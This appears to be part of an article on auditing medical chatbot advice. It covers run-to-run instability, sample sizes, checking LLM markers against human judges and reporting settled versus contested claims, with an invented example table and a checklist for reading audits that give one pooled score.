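### Repeated runs

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave an AI model 16 invented medical cases ten times each and compared its decisions. Two runs of the same case disagreed 8.7% of the time. Across six models, this rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. They call this rate the instability floor, because an auditor has to know it before attributing a change in a model's decisions to the wording or the patient's identity.

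If a chatbot makes a claim with probability p, two runs will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). A chatbot that is right 90% of the time therefore disagrees with itself in 18% of pairs. When the auditor compares two wordings, with probabilities p and q:

expected disagreement = average of the two floors + (p − q)²

Suppose a chatbot makes a reassuring claim 50% of the time when a question is worded with worry and 60% of the time when it is worded with hope. The floors, meaning how often two answers to the same wording disagree, are then 50% for the worried wording and 48% for the hopeful one. Answers to different wordings are expected to disagree 50% of the time, just one point above the average of the floors. An auditor who compared only disagreement rates would almost certainly miss the effect. A better test is whether the hopeful wording produces more reassuring claims than the worried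 one.

Taking the majority answer from five runs removed 39% of the instability in the main model. But a patient usually reads one reply, so the main score should come from single replies. For the most dangerous questions, the auditor needs many more runs. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer one time in ten, five runs have only a 41% chance of catching it, and it takes 29 runs to reach 95%.

Repeating the same questions in an audit can't replace adding new ones. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, began with six cases and asked about each one repeatedly. With only six cases, even a difference in the same direction in all of them would have a 1 in 32 probability of arising by chance, too high to count as significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. They added 50 more cases.

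Repeating questions is cheap, at least when the answers are short. Young and Matthews paid $14.68 for about 37,000 replies from commercial services. Marking the replies is more expensive, and auditors may want to give that job to another model. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) shows why they should check that model first. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with physicians 68% of the time, about as often as physicians agreed with one another. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 agreed with physicians only 28% to 30% of the time, though Claude reached 91% on a set of emergency cases. An automated marker that is reliable on questions about blood tests may not be reliable on questions about puberty blockers, so auditors need to check it against human markers separately for settled and contested questions.

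### What to report

CHART, a reporting checklist for studies of chatbot health advice, covers much of what readers need. According to *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, it calls for the exact model, how researchers developed and submitted the prompts, the reference standard, saved replies and any potentially harmful answers. But an auditor could report all this and still pool settled and contested questions into one score.

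The example below shows invented results for two chatbots, with 62 settled and 62 contested claims, each from a separate question. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| **Settled claims** | | |
| Correct | 52, or 84% (73–91%) | 44, or 71% (59–81%) |
| Incomplete / wrong / refused | 6 / 3 / 1 | 12 / 4 / 2 |
| Wrong answers that could cause severe harm | 3 | 0 |
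| Harm-weighted score | 83% | 86% |
| **Contested claims** | | |
| Evidence and certainty correct | 21, or 34% (23–46%) | 47, or 76% (64–85%) |
| Positions attributed | 40 | 50 |
| Facts and values separated | 35 | 49 |
| Consistent across wordings | 28 | 43 |
| Average points out of 4 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| **Both groups** | | |
| Disagreement between identical runs | 9% | 6% |
| Pooled score, unweighted | 69% | 78% |

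Model C gives more fully correct answers on settled claims, but three of its mistakes could cause severe harm. Model D is much better at describing weak evidence. The auditor should publish the questions, labels, answer key and replies with the table, and state the dates and country of the test.

### Checking an audit that reports one number

Readers can still learn something from a published audit that gives only a pooled score:

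- Read the questions, if they are available, and look for ones on which major guidelines or evidence reviews disagree.
- Find out whose answer counted as correct, and whether that source has changed since.
- Divide 1 by the square root of the number of questions for a rough margin of error. For 20 questions this is about 22 percentage points.
- Check the model, the date, the number of runs and the treatment of refusals. *Reliability and readability of five large language models in answering patient-oriented questions*, for example, used single replies and did not test whether the results would repeat.
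- Recalculate percentages from the counts. Uysal and colleagues write that 50% of ChatGPT-4o's treatment replies were good, but their counts show 25 out of 30, or 83%. The 50% is its share of all the good treatment replies from the three chatbots.

If the auditor marked every answer right or wrong, a reader who can estimate the share of settled questions, s, can work out the possible range of the settled score from the pooled score, P. The lowest possible settled score is (P − (1 − s)) / s, or zero if that is negative, and the highest is P / s, capped at 100%. If the pooled score is 80% and 70% of the questions are settled, the chatbot got between 71% and 100% of the settled ones right.
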